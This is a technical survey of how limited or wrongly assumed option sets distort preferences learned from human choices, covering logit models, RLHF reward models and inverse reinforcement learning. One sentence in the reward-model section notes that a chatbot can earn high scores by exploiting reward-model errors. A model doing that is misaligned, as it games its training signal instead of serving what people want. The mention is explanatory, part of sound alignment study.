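# How restricted option sets distort preferences learned from human choices

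## How preferences are inferred from choices

Preference inference means estimating what people value from the choices they make. Economists have relied on it for decades. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Danish case in which a team estimated car buyers' preferences from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then predicted what the same buyers would do at other tax rates. Developers of AI systems now also infer preferences from the films viewers pick, the way people steer robots, and the choices of annotators who read two chatbot answers and mark the better one.

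Choices are attractive evidence of preferences because people find them easy to make. As Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, hardly anyone can put a meaningful number on the quality of a paragraph, but most people can say which of two paragraphs is better. However, people can choose only from the options available to them. A viewer who picks the least bad film on a short list reveals little about films not on the list. A learner (an algorithm or an analyst) that is mistaken about what was on the list can reach a false conclusion.

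Economists call the idea of inferring preferences from choices revealed preference, and Rawat traces its formal version to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. In the simplest form, an observer sees a person choose one option and concludes that the person prefers it to everything else that was available. This conclusion depends heavily on which options count as available. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) examines how much of the inference holds when people overlook some of their options.

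### The logit choice rule

Real people are not perfectly consistent. The same shopper may buy one brand on Monday and another on Friday, so a learner needs a rule that turns values into probabilities. The usual one, in economics and machine learning alike, is the logit choice rule. If a person chooses from a set of options C, and v(a) stands for the value of option a to that person, then

$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

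The numerator grows with the value of the option. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every option in the set, so the probabilities sum to one. The rationality parameter β controls how closely choices follow values: when it is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is large, the person picks the most valuable option almost every time. With β at 1, a viewer for whom three films are worth 2, 1 and 0 picks them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

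Economists usually derive the rule by assuming that each option has a value plus an extra that the person can see and the analyst cannot, such as a passing mood or a friend's recommendation. The person takes the option with the highest total. If the extras are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. Machine-learning researchers call the same behaviour Boltzmann-rational choice and more often treat the randomness as part of the behaviour. The two traditions arrive at the same probabilities, as Rawat and Rust show, but neither derivation shows that people choose this way. Rawat and Rust also call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and explain its appeal largely by the computation it saves.

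Dividing the probability of one option by that of another makes the denominator cancel:

$$\frac{P(a \mid C)}{P(b \mid C)} = e^{\beta\,(v(a) - v(b))}$$

The odds between two options therefore depend on those two options alone, a property called Luce independence. If the third film disappears from the viewer's list, the probabilities of the remaining two rise to 73% and 27%, but the first is still about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Under this formula, only differences in value matter, so adding ten to the value of every film has no observable effect.

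Unlike the odds, the probabilities depend on the option set, because every option in it contributes to the denominator. A learner that includes the wrong options in the denominator will miscalculate how surprising a choice was, and so how much to infer from it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

With only two options, the logit rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who wrote a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. The probability of choosing a over b depends only on the gap between their scores. When β is 1, a gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

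Reward models usually rest on this formula. A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgements to give each output a score, which then guides the training of another model, such as a chatbot. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard procedure. Developers collect prompts and, for each prompt, two candidate responses, the model-written answers among which an annotator chooses. They then take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. The network produces a score for the preferred response, r_w, and another for the rejected response, r_l. Training adjusts the network so as to make the following penalty small on average across all the comparisons:

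$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here σ converts the gap in scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, with β included in the scale of the scores. If the network scores the two responses equally, it gives the annotator's verdict a probability of 50% and the penalty is 0.69. The penalty falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. They add a second penalty for moving too far from its starting point, because a chatbot that does so can get high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model.

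Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a comparison from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer, and from that label the reward model learns to score it above the first. But the label does not show whether the user preferred it for the correct name, the extra detail or the note of caution. It also does not show whether the user would have liked just "Cyril Ramaphosa" even more, since neither model gave that answer.

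Other comparisons in a large dataset may separate these features, but only if the responses vary in the right ways. Rawat notes that comparisons determine differences in reward only over the range of outputs that people compared. A reward model will still score any text, including kinds of answer that no annotator saw, but its scores outside that range are extrapolations. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that fits the same formula to the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

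### Behaviour as a choice

Much human behaviour is not a response to an explicit question, but preferences can still be inferred from it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals (the reward function) that would explain someone's observed behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives typical cases. An engineer watches expert pilots fly a helicopter and wants a reward function that would lead an automatic system to fly the same way. A marketing analyst has a log of purchases and redeemed coupons and wants to predict how customers will respond to a new offer. The learner treats the observed behaviour, called the demonstration, as the option the person chose from all the behaviours open to them.

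The set of options a person is assumed to choose from can be enormous. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from about 110 million trips, treating each trip as a choice among the infinitely many valid routes from its origin to its destination. For driving, the learned rewards increased the number of recommended routes that exactly matched the route a person took by 15.9% over a baseline with hand-tuned penalties.

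A reward learned by matching people's behaviour can also reflect errors that have nothing to do with their preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. This improved the routes, as intended, but the reward made up for a map error and doesn't show that drivers like passing the gate.

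*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes comparisons, demonstrations and several other kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options. In this framework, a learner interpreting a choice needs to know the set from which the person explicitly or implicitly chose. It also needs a grounding function that maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for, since only behaviour has a reward. The logit rule then gives the probability of the person's choice under any candidate reward function, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer how likely each reward function is to be the right one.

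| Feedback | Options the learner assumes | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Off switch | Press it, or do nothing | Stop here for good, or carry on as planned |
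| Spoken instruction | Every instruction in the domain | Any trajectory consistent with the words |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Under this framework, pressing a robot's off switch is evidence of a preference, even though the press has no obvious reward of its own. The person could have left the robot alone, so the press implies that they preferred it to stop rather than carry on. The options a person passed over also help a robot interpret language. A robot that stands still complies perfectly with the instruction "Do not go into the water", but Jeon and colleagues argue that someone who wanted it to do nothing would have said that instead. The robot should therefore infer that it ought to move.

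These inferences depend on correctly identifying the options the person had. If the person couldn't reach the off switch, their failure to press it isn't evidence of approval. Implicit option sets are useful because nobody has to list every option for the person. But Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the learner never observes such a set, so it may assume the wrong one and infer a worse reward.

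### What was offered, noticed and assumed

A person's choice set is the set of options they actually choose from. It may differ from the offered set, which is the set of options someone put in front of them. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) describes an intermediate step in which people narrow the offered set to the few alternatives they will examine, because examining options takes effort. These alternatives form the consideration set. The assumed set is the set of options that the learner believes the person chose from.

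When an annotator compares two short answers, the three sets will usually coincide, since it is hard to overlook one of two texts. In other settings they can differ. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that the standard revealed-preference argument assumes people consider every feasible alternative, while research in marketing and psychology has found that shoppers do not consider every brand on the market. Drivers are also unlikely to consider infinitely many routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all paths within some horizon and rely on approximations beyond it. A version of their algorithm with that structure produced the best routes, but for driving it beat the next-best method by only 0.4%, which is weak evidence that drivers think this way.

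Not knowing which options people noticed can, in principle, make it impossible to infer their preferences from their choices. Suppose a shopper buys brand A on 70% of visits and brand B on the rest. The shopper may like A better, or may notice only A on 70% of visits and only B on the others, in which case the purchases carry no information about taste. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) states the general result that attention alone can account for any pattern of choices, whatever the person's preferences, because one can always suppose that people noticed only what they chose.

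*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* objects that this describes most economic decisions poorly, since it leaves out comparing the options. That seems right for a shopper reading labels at a shelf, but the objection rests on plausibility, and purchase records alone cannot confirm or refute it. Progress requires some assumption about how attention works. Masatlioglu and colleagues show that, with such an assumption, an analyst can sometimes infer both what a person prefers and what they noticed.

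### A worked example

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives a simple example of what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. A supermarket stocks an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, dull-looking pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot watching the purchase assumes that the shopper considered both packs, and concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

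The example has no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Let the robot start with two equally likely hypotheses. If the shopper likes flashy packaging, the flashy pack is worth 2 and the dull pack 0. If the shopper likes value for money, the figures are the other way round. With β at 1, the logit rule gives the probability of buying the flashy pack under each hypothesis:

$$P(\text{flashy} \mid \text{likes flashy}) = \frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88 \qquad P(\text{flashy} \mid \text{likes value}) = \frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^2} \approx 0.12$$

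By Bayes' rule, one purchase raises the robot's belief in "likes flashy packaging" from 50% to 88%. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, so after three purchases the odds are about 403 to 1, or 99.8%.

If the robot is given the correct set, which contains only the flashy pack, the numerator and denominator of the logit rule are identical, so the probability of the purchase is 1 under both hypotheses. The robot's belief stays at 50% however many purchases it observes. The shopper may well be a bargain hunter who would have bought the dull pack if they had noticed it. More data of the same kind does not help a robot with the wrong set, because the robot counts each repeat of the same oversight as new evidence.

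A robot does better if it allows for the possibility that the shopper never notices the dull pack. Suppose it gives this a 50% chance, whatever the shopper's tastes. After one flashy purchase, it puts the probability that the shopper likes flashy packaging at only 63%. That probability is still 63% after three flashy purchases in a row, and falls to 56% after ten. It falls because, with β at 1, even a lover of flashy packaging who saw both packs would buy the dull one about one time in eight, so a long run of flashy purchases suggests inattention. The correction is weaker if β is high. A lover of flashy packaging who saw both packs would then buy the flashy one every time, so the robot can't use the run to tell that taste from inattention, and the probability settles near 67%.

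### Four separate problems

The peanut robot's mistake is one of four problems that limited option sets can cause. These problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others.

1. The wanted option is absent. The shopper would like unsalted peanuts and the shop sells none. This is an unmet need, something a person would value that none of the options offered provides, and the purchase leaves no trace of it even if the learner knows exactly which packs the shopper considered.
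2. The learner is wrong about the set. This is choice-set misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed set and the person's actual choice set. The peanut robot suffers from it, and the damage varies with the kind of mismatch.
3. Someone selected the set according to the person's tastes. An online shop might show cheap packs mainly to customers it already believes to be bargain hunters. Cheap packs then sell well among the people who see them, and a learner that takes those people for typical customers will overestimate how much everyone else wants a cheap pack. The name for this bias is choice-set confounding.
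4. The set changes how the person chooses. Put a third, absurdly expensive pack on the shelf, and the flashy pack may start to look reasonable to a shopper who would otherwise have passed it over. A shift of this kind in the odds between the first two packs is a context effect, and it breaks Luce independence, so the logit rule gives the wrong probabilities even when the learner knows the set perfectly.

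## Mathematical results on what limited comparisons can identify

The peanut robot went wrong because it was mistaken about what the shopper had noticed. But even a learner that knows the options exactly and observes an unlimited number of choices can still fail to learn what people want. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if an unlimited amount of data of that kind would determine it uniquely. Otherwise, several answers fit equally well, however much of that data is collected.

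### Comparisons in pairs

Liu and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley-Terry model, pairwise data identify only differences in score. Suppose annotators' choices show that answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, and answer C scores 2 points more than answer D. If nobody compared A or B with C or D, A could be far better or far worse than C, and the data would not determine which. Enough comparisons of B with C would determine all the missing differences, because score differences add up from one comparison to the next.

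Preference data for chatbots have many such breaks, since annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) write that they would expect a dataset covering many questions to contain no comparisons between answers to different questions. A reward model still puts all the answers on a single scale. This is harmless as long as the chatbot only chooses among answers to the same prompt. But it would mislead a developer who concluded that the chatbot handles one prompt better than another because its answer scored higher.

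Reward models carry information from one answer to another through the features that answers share. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (\phi(a) - \phi(b))\big)$$

where φ(a) lists the features of answer a, w lists the weights, and σ is the same function as before. Only the differences between the two feature lists enter the formula. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data identify the weights only in the directions that affect those differences.

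Suppose that answers have two features, accuracy and warmth, and that in every pair one answer is one unit more accurate while both are equally warm. If the more accurate answer wins 80% of the time, the weight on accuracy must be ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The weight on warmth could be 5, 0 or −5 without changing the probability of any observed choice, so something other than the annotators' choices has to determine it. This is the prior in Bayesian estimation and often regularisation in ordinary training. Regularisation penalises large weights, and here it would set the weight on warmth to zero. The resulting reward model would give warmth no value, even though the annotators never compared answers that differed in warmth.

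Comparisons also can't separate the weights of two features that always change together. If one answer in every pair is one unit more accurate and one unit warmer, an 80% win rate for that answer implies only that the two weights add up to 1.39. Annotators may care only about accuracy, only about warmth, or about both. A penalty on squared weights would split the total evenly, at about 0.69 each, whatever the annotators actually value. This becomes a problem when the chatbot starts producing answers that are warm but wrong, because their scores depend on how the total is split.

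Even the weight on accuracy depends on an assumption about mistakes. An 80% win rate translates into a gap of 1.39 only under the formula's assumption that annotators err more often when two answers are close in value, and at specific rates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out an odd consequence, which is that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. An annotator who never errs always picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the choices reveal the order of the answers but not the distances between them. With logit noise, the error rate measures the distance. The paper stresses that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having enough repetitions of each comparison to estimate its error rate.

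### When leaving options out does no harm

Restricted sets do not always damage inference. A household looking for a home may choose from thousands of dwellings, and the denominator of the logit rule has a term for each one. McFadden showed in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978) that an analyst can discard most of those dwellings and still recover the household's preferences.

The analyst keeps the dwelling that the household chose, adds a few others, and treats this short list D as if it had been the whole choice set. A shorter list has fewer rivals in the denominator, so the plain logit rule would overstate the probability of the choice. McFadden's correction adds a term to the value of each option on the list:

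$$P(i \mid D) = \frac{e^{V_i + \ln \pi(D \mid i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{V_j + \ln \pi(D \mid j)}}$$

V is the value of an option, with β absorbed into its scale, and π(D | j) is the probability that the analyst would have drawn up the same list D if the household had chosen j. *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) derives the formula from Bayes' rule. The probability that the household chose i, given the list, is proportional to the probability of choosing i from the full set multiplied by the probability of drawing D after that choice. Under the logit rule, the probability of choosing i from the full set has the same large denominator for every i, so it cancels.

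Suppose a town has 900 flats and 100 houses, all equally attractive, so about 90% of households choose a flat. For each household, the analyst pairs the chosen dwelling with a random dwelling of the other type. The flat is the chosen dwelling in about 90% of these pairs, so fitting an uncorrected logit model would give flats an estimated value ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than houses. But the analyst had a 1/100 chance of drawing any particular house to pair with a chosen flat, and only a 1/900 chance of drawing any particular flat to pair with a chosen house. The correction terms for these probabilities differ by ln 9, which reduces the estimated gap to zero.

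McFadden's result has two main conditions. The analyst's sampling method must have been able to produce the same list whichever option on it the household had chosen, and the choices must follow the logit rule. If the list would have been equally likely in each case, as when the analyst adds dwellings uniformly at random, the correction terms are equal and cancel, so the analyst can use the plain formula.

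The guarantee covers what happens as the number of households grows, not how long the list should be. Dekker and Bansal cite advice to include at least an eighth of the full set, and preferably a quarter. They also show that for Bayesian estimates from limited data, it is enough to draw the list so that it would have been equally likely whichever of its options had been chosen. This minimises the information lost, which other ways of drawing the list are not guaranteed to do.

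In McFadden's setting, households could choose from the whole market, and only the analyst's data left out some of the dwellings. An annotator shown two answers can choose only between those two. If Luce independence holds, this restriction does not change the odds between them. But it does matter when no available option meets a need. If no dwelling on the market has a garden, for example, no method of sampling dwellings will reveal how much households value one.

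The logit condition is also easy to violate. Guevara and Ben-Akiva observe that it is most likely to fail in large choice sets, since nearby dwellings tend to share features that the analyst has not measured. For example, a household put off by the noise of one street will reject every home on it.

### Red bus and blue bus

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) credits the standard counterexample to Luce independence to a 1960 review by the economist Gérard Debreu. Commuters in a town can drive or take a blue bus, and half of them do each. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Under the logit rule, the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay at one to one. The odds between the two buses are also one to one, so the rule predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, and the car's share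 will fall from 50% to 33%. In reality, drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split evenly, with a quarter of all commuters on each bus.

The logit rule fails here because it assumes that the unobserved extras in each option's value are independent. Someone who dislikes buses dislikes both of them. McFadden's remedy groups similar options and adds a parameter s for how similar they are, from 0 for unrelated options up to a limit of 1 for interchangeable ones. When all three options have equal value, the car's share is

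$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,1-s}}$$

This gives 33% when s is 0, 41% when s is 0.5, and 50% as s approaches 1.

Pairwise data would not help find s in this example, because car against blue bus, car against red bus and blue bus against red bus all split 50-50, however similar the buses are. A planner who had asked people only about pairs could not tell whether the new bus would take a third of the drivers or none.

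A population can violate Luce independence even when every individual in it satisfies the condition. Suppose half of the commuters strongly prefer driving, half strongly prefer buses, and each follows the logit rule perfectly. Each commuter then satisfies Luce independence, but the arrival of the red bus changes the town's overall odds of choosing the car over the blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1.

### Groups whose members disagree

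Reward models usually learn from many annotators, so the learner has to combine their preferences as well as estimate them. A natural requirement is that the group's ranking of two options should not depend on which other options people compared, a property called aggregate independence. Voting theorists call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but economists use that name for Luce independence, which concerns how people choose from the set in front of them rather than the ranking that a learner computes from their choices. Aggregate independence can fail even if nobody's choice between two options changes.

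Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green changes nobody's mind about red and blue, but it produces these win rates:

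| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Red now has the highest average, because everyone prefers it to green. A reward model trained on all three pairs will rank red first.

The reason lies in how the Bradley-Terry model fits data that it cannot match exactly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof. Give each option its own score, and suppose there are unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn options. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score slightly makes no difference to the penalty. This holds only when each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

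$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

The right-hand side rises as r(y) rises, so an option with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The model therefore ranks options by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, a voting rule called the Borda count. The average depends on the pool of rivals, so the ranking does too. In the colour example, with each pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores put red about 0.3 points above blue. These scores imply that people prefer red to blue 58% of the time, but in the direct comparison they preferred red 40% of the time.

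Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked this with copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They generated 2,048 synthetic comparisons from this population for a prompt about favourite colours, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train the copies. Copies trained on data with two colours almost always answered blue, while those trained on data that also included green almost always answered red.

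The simulation confirms the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice, because the population was built to produce the reversal. The near-certain answers also depend on a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is debatable whether red is the wrong answer. Nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. But anyone who defends red on those grounds has to explain why removing green from the dataset should make blue win, when the five people's views have not changed.

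The choice of candidates affects the result because annotators disagree. If they all shared one set of values and followed the logit rule, the Bradley-Terry model could match every win rate exactly, and adding green would not change the gap between red and blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random in such a way that, on average, its pick gets at least as many votes as any rival method's pick when people vote between the two. If one option beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. A model trained on this principle answered blue whether or not green was included.

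Win rates also don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose each member of one group values answer A at 0.19 points more than answer B. In a second group, two people in three prefer A by 1.5 points and the other prefers B by 5. Under the logit rule, A wins about 55% of comparisons in both groups, but the second group values B more on average, by 0.67 points. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons, any learning method can be arbitrarily far from the average reward. Averaging also assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, which pairwise choices cannot establish.

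### Near-duplicate answers

Near-copies of an answer can also change the pool of rivals. If the colour example included three more shades of red that people regard as practically the same as the original, blue would still win 60% of its comparisons against each rival. Red would win only half of its comparisons against its near-copies, so its average would fall from 70% to 58%, and blue would take first place.

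This matters for chatbots because a language model may write many versions of one answer, differing only in wording. Procaccia and colleagues call such answers approximate clones. They define a learning method as robust if adding an answer close enough to an existing one gives both nearly the same reward and barely changes any other reward. They prove that the standard method, Bradley-Terry fitting with regularisation, is not robust.

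They illustrate the result with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original dataset gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After they added approximate clones to the dataset, descriptions about art scored highest.

The proposed remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In one of the paper's examples, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the dataset contains the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third point at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025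 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original's 0.375, and the weights of the other two points drop to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators give similar values to similar answers. In the Paris example, the method's scores for the three topics barely changed.

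The Paris data are synthetic, and Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how common such clones are in real datasets. Their theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. Halpern and colleagues add that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures distance between answers. Two answers that differ by the word "not" may be close by one measure and far apart by another.

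The method also uses each answer in the dataset to represent the unobserved answers nearest to it. This is a reasonable way to correct for overcrowding, but it cannot show that people would have loved an answer unlike any in the dataset, because it assigns that answer the judgment annotators gave its nearest neighbour.

Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies of an option do not affect maximal lotteries, but that near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

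### What choices among three add

The planner in the bus example could have learned how people see the two buses by offering all three options at once. If a third of people pick the car, people see the buses as unrelated, and if half do, people see them as interchangeable. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turn this idea into a general result.

In a probit model, the values of the options vary from person to person according to a joint normal distribution. The distribution has a mean for each option, which reflects how much people like it on average, and a covariance for each pair, which reflects whether people who like one option tend to like the other. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances provably produce exactly the same pairwise choices. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, and each option in a pair is chosen half the time whatever the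 covariances are.

Choices of the best of three remove the ambiguity. Combined with pairwise choices, they give the probability of every complete ranking of three options:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three})$$

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these ranking probabilities identify all the means and covariances, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit of measurement. They also show that the number of observations needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and that no method can do much better. However, their guarantee weakens extremely steeply when some rankings are rare. If hardly anyone ranks a certain option first, it takes a lot of data to learn what those few people have in common.

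In simulations with equal means and strong correlations, each model predicted a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. A probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while a logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were both right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The gains on real data were much smaller. On one set of sushi rankings, the best-of-three probit model was right 68% of the time, against 66% for the logit model, and on Netflix film ratings the two models were equally accurate. Some films and dishes are more popular than others, and a logit model already captures that.

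The correlations still affected which options to offer, because a second popular item adds little to a menu if the same people like both. Under the logit model, the best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna. Under the model trained on best-of-three choices, it was tuna and sea urchin, a divisive dish that tends to appeal to people who are less keen on tuna.

Halpern and colleagues describe another way to get similar information, by asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one. With only one answer per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses can look the same as one that is sharply divided. Under some structural conditions, two answers per person reveal the mix of preferences in the population.

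These results assume that a third option does not alter how people compare the first two. If it does, the model will misrepresent the context effect as a correlation in taste.

### Behaviour in one environment and in several

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where an environment takes the place of a list. An environment consists of the situations a person can be in (called states), the actions they can take, and the consequences of each action, so it determines which behaviours they can choose between.

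Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square labelled x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y and pass through y whenever this does not lengthen the route. Both explanations fit everything the agent does in that maze, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one rearranged maze, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value and roughly how much.

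Amin and Singh distinguish this ambiguity from a more superficial one. Adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes what an optimal agent does in any environment. No experiment can detect such a change, and ignoring it does no harm. The uncertainty about y, by contrast, comes from the limits of one particular maze.

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown in a single environment. Even if a person follows the logit rule and the learner observes unlimited behaviour, three kinds of change to the reward go undetected. The first affects steps that the person can never reach, whose rewards could be anything. They are the counterpart of answers that no annotator saw. Another is known as potential shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

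$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount rate, the factor by which the person values a reward less for each step of delay. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state. Every route from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the person has no reason to behave differently.

The remaining change alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to a good road or a bad road with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each road average 1, and so do rewards of 10 for the good road and −8 for the bad one. The person will behave the same way under both sets of rewards.

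Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this last ambiguity, since an annotator can judge the good and bad outcomes separately. They still leave some potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable steps undetermined. If annotators can compare any two fragments of behaviour, including a single step against doing nothing, logit choices identify the reward of every step that is possible in the environment.

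Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data are sufficient for learning to act well in the same environment. The reward functions that fit the data equally well also have the same best behaviour there. They can disagree once the environment changes. If the action in the example now always leads to the bad road, its value is 1 under one of the two reward functions and −8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from behaviour can take essentially any value wherever the consequences of actions have changed. This result holds only if the reward depends on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. With simpler reward functions, the ambiguity about chance outcomes disappears.

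Observing the same person in several environments reduces the ambiguity. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can design environments at will. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states through a knockout tournament, in which the agent can either stay in one state or move to another. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The next environment worsens the odds if the agent accepted the gamble and improves them if it refused. The odds at which the agent becomes indifferent give the state's value on a scale from worst to best. One environment can offer such a choice in every state at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, around twenty environments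 would be enough.

This method needs an agent that always behaves optimally and an experimenter who can observe what it would do in every state. Amin and Singh call unlimited control over environments unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only place walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes one at a time, with several settings of a standard learning method. Even the best combination misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average.

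When the number of mazes is limited, they propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. They prove that this rule learns nearly as much as the best possible strategy while needing only modestly more mazes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity, aiming to generalise to new tasks. It points out that a single environment leaves the reward unidentified even when the person can actively help the robot resolve its uncertainty.

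## Proofs, simulations and a robot study of wrongly assumed options

So far the learner has known which options people had, but a robot watching someone work usually sees only what the person did. It has to guess what else they could have done, or would have thought of doing. Two papers from 2020 founded the study of what happens when this guess is wrong, and they give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues, who came up with the peanut example, suggest that a robot should err towards assuming people had many options. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming they had few.

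### Five kinds of mistake

If a person chooses an option outside the set the robot assumed, the robot can tell that the set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe default behaviour. Their classification covers the harder cases, in which the person's choice is in the assumed set and so gives no sign of the error.

The classification depends on how the two sets overlap and which of them contains the best option, meaning the best by the person's real preferences among all the options in either set.

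| Class | The robot's assumed set | The best option |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | In both sets |
| A2 | Has all the person's options plus some extra ones | In both sets |
| A3 | Leaves out some options and adds others | In both sets |
| B2 | Has all the person's options plus some extra ones | Only in the assumed set |
| B3 | Leaves out some options and adds others | Only in the assumed set |

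Class B1 does not exist, because an assumed set that only leaves options out cannot contain one that the person lacked. In classes B2 and B3, the robot believes that the person turned down something better than what they chose, when that option was never available to them. The peanut robot makes a B2 mistake if the shopper is a bargain hunter. If the shopper does like flashy packaging, the same wrong assumption is an A2 mistake, and the robot's conclusion happens to be right.

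### What the mistakes cost in simulation

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage from wrongly assumed options in four simulated worlds, each a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right, which is worth 2 points. Some squares contain lava, and every step carries a penalty. The robot is given the goal's value, but has to learn from a demonstration how much the person minds lava and how much they mind taking longer.

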